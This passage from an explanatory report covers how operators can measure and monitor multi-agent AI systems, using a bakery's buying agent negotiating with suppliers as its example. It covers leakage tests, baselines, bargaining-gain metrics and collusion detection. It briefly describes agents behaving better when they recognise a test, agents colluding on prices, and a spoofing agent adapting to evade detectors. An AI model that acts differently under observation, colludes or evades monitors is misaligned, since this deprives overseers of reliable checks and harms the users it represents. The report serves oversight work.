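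The bakery can impose these rules on its own two agents. A marketplace could also require the suppliers to use the form and sign their records. Without a marketplace, the bakery can still hide each supplier's quote from the others, but it can't stop the suppliers from comparing quotes elsewhere.

### Measures an operator can compute

Reading agents' messages or reasoning is an imperfect check, so an operator should also measure results.

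Comparing a team with a full-information baseline shows how much it loses by dividing its facts. The operator gives a single agent all the facts from a sample of finished jobs and subtracts the team's score from that agent's score. If the team chose correctly in 35 of 50 jobs and the single agent in 40, the gap is 10 percentage points, though a difference that small could easily be chance. The test mainly requires repeated runs and someone to judge the answers. Teams in which every member had all the facts sometimes did better than a single agent, so the single agent's score is not an upper limit. The test also puts all the facts into one context, which may be what the operator wanted to avoid. In that case, the operator can use invented data. Reid and colleagues also recommend comparisons with human teams and with the system's own earlier results, which would reveal a gradual decline.

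For bargaining agents, the operator can calculate the share of possible gains achieved:

share = gains from the actual deal / gains from the best possible deal

Buying from A would create gains of $10,000, since the ovens are worth $50,000 to the bakery and cost $40,000 to supply and deliver. Buying from B would create $5,000, or 50% of the possible gains. A failed negotiation counts as zero if a worthwhile deal was possible. The operator should also record how the two sides divide the gains. If A raised its quote to $47,000 and the bakery accepted, the deal would still achieve 100% of the possible gains, but the bakery would keep only $1,000 of the $10,000.

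The operator needs to know both sides' true values, but real principals have good reason to hide them. It can build test markets with assigned values, though these take staff time and are somewhat less realistic. In live use, the bakery can at least track the difference between its own limit and what it pays.

An operator can measure leakage by putting an invented fact, such as the name of a nonexistent project, into one agent's context and then searching for it in messages, shared memory and final outputs. The 2026 framework advises running such tests for as long as the real task lasts, because agents become worse at withholding information in long conversations. A text search misses paraphrases. A second language model can look for those, but the operator has to check its verdicts against human judgments, and check again whenever the task or the models change.

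The operator can test whether an agent's behaviour leaks a secret by varying the secret between test runs. For example, the operator gives the buying agent a limit of $50,000 in half of the runs and $60,000 in the rest, then asks an observer who sees only the offers to guess the limit in each run. An observer who learns nothing from the offers will be right about half the time, so 70% accuracy over many runs would show that the offers reveal something about the limit.

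These tests need many runs, because even 100 runs without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of 3%. Invented facts can contaminate real work, so the tests belong in a separate copy of the system. Agents that recognise a test may behave better than usual. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by telling some agents that they are being observed and others that they are not.

Price trends can reveal collusion that leaves no trace in messages. The framework cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. The software did not use language models, and the programs had no explicit way to communicate. An operator should track margins over cost as well as prices, since sellers may all raise their prices when the wholesale price goes up, without colluding. However, sellers may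 refuse to share their costs, and a false alarm could lead the operator to suspend honest traders. A company gains when its own agents collude, so the marketplace or a regulator has more reason than the company to look for collusion.

A monitor can be useful even if agents learn to evade it. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of spoofing, a trading tactic that misleads other traders about the market. As the detectors improved, the spoofer could adapt to evade them, but its tactic then worked less well. Hammond and colleagues also cite evidence that allowing only larger steps between prices, a measure that requires no monitoring, can hinder collusion.

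An operator can detect poor representation that users don't notice, as in Project Deal, by comparing outcomes across users with different models, such as the prices they pay for similar goods. This takes a lot of data. If the standard deviation of those prices is half the average, detecting a difference of one-eighth of the average takes about 250 purchases with each model. The comparison can also mislead, because users who choose a stronger model may be richer or buy different things. Assigning models at random would solve this problem, but it would knowingly give some users a worse agent, so the operator should ask for their consent or use only test purchases.

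### The records as a new risk

Most of these measures require the operator to collect in one place facts that the system's design had kept apart. An intruder who read the bakery's complete log would find its price limit, all three quotes and perhaps the manager's phone number. A dishonest employee could sell the quotes to a competitor. A monitoring log is also another stored copy of the agents' messages.

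Deleting everything quickly would leave investigators without evidence after an incident like the one at OpenAI. An operator can instead keep full messages for a limited time and a less detailed record for longer. In its long-term record, the bakery might note that the buying agent received the price limit on 3 February but leave out the amount. If several organisations are involved, each can keep its own signed records and combine them with the others' only for an investigation. This makes routine monitoring across organisations harder, so a pattern such as price-fixing may stay hidden until someone has another reason to investigate.
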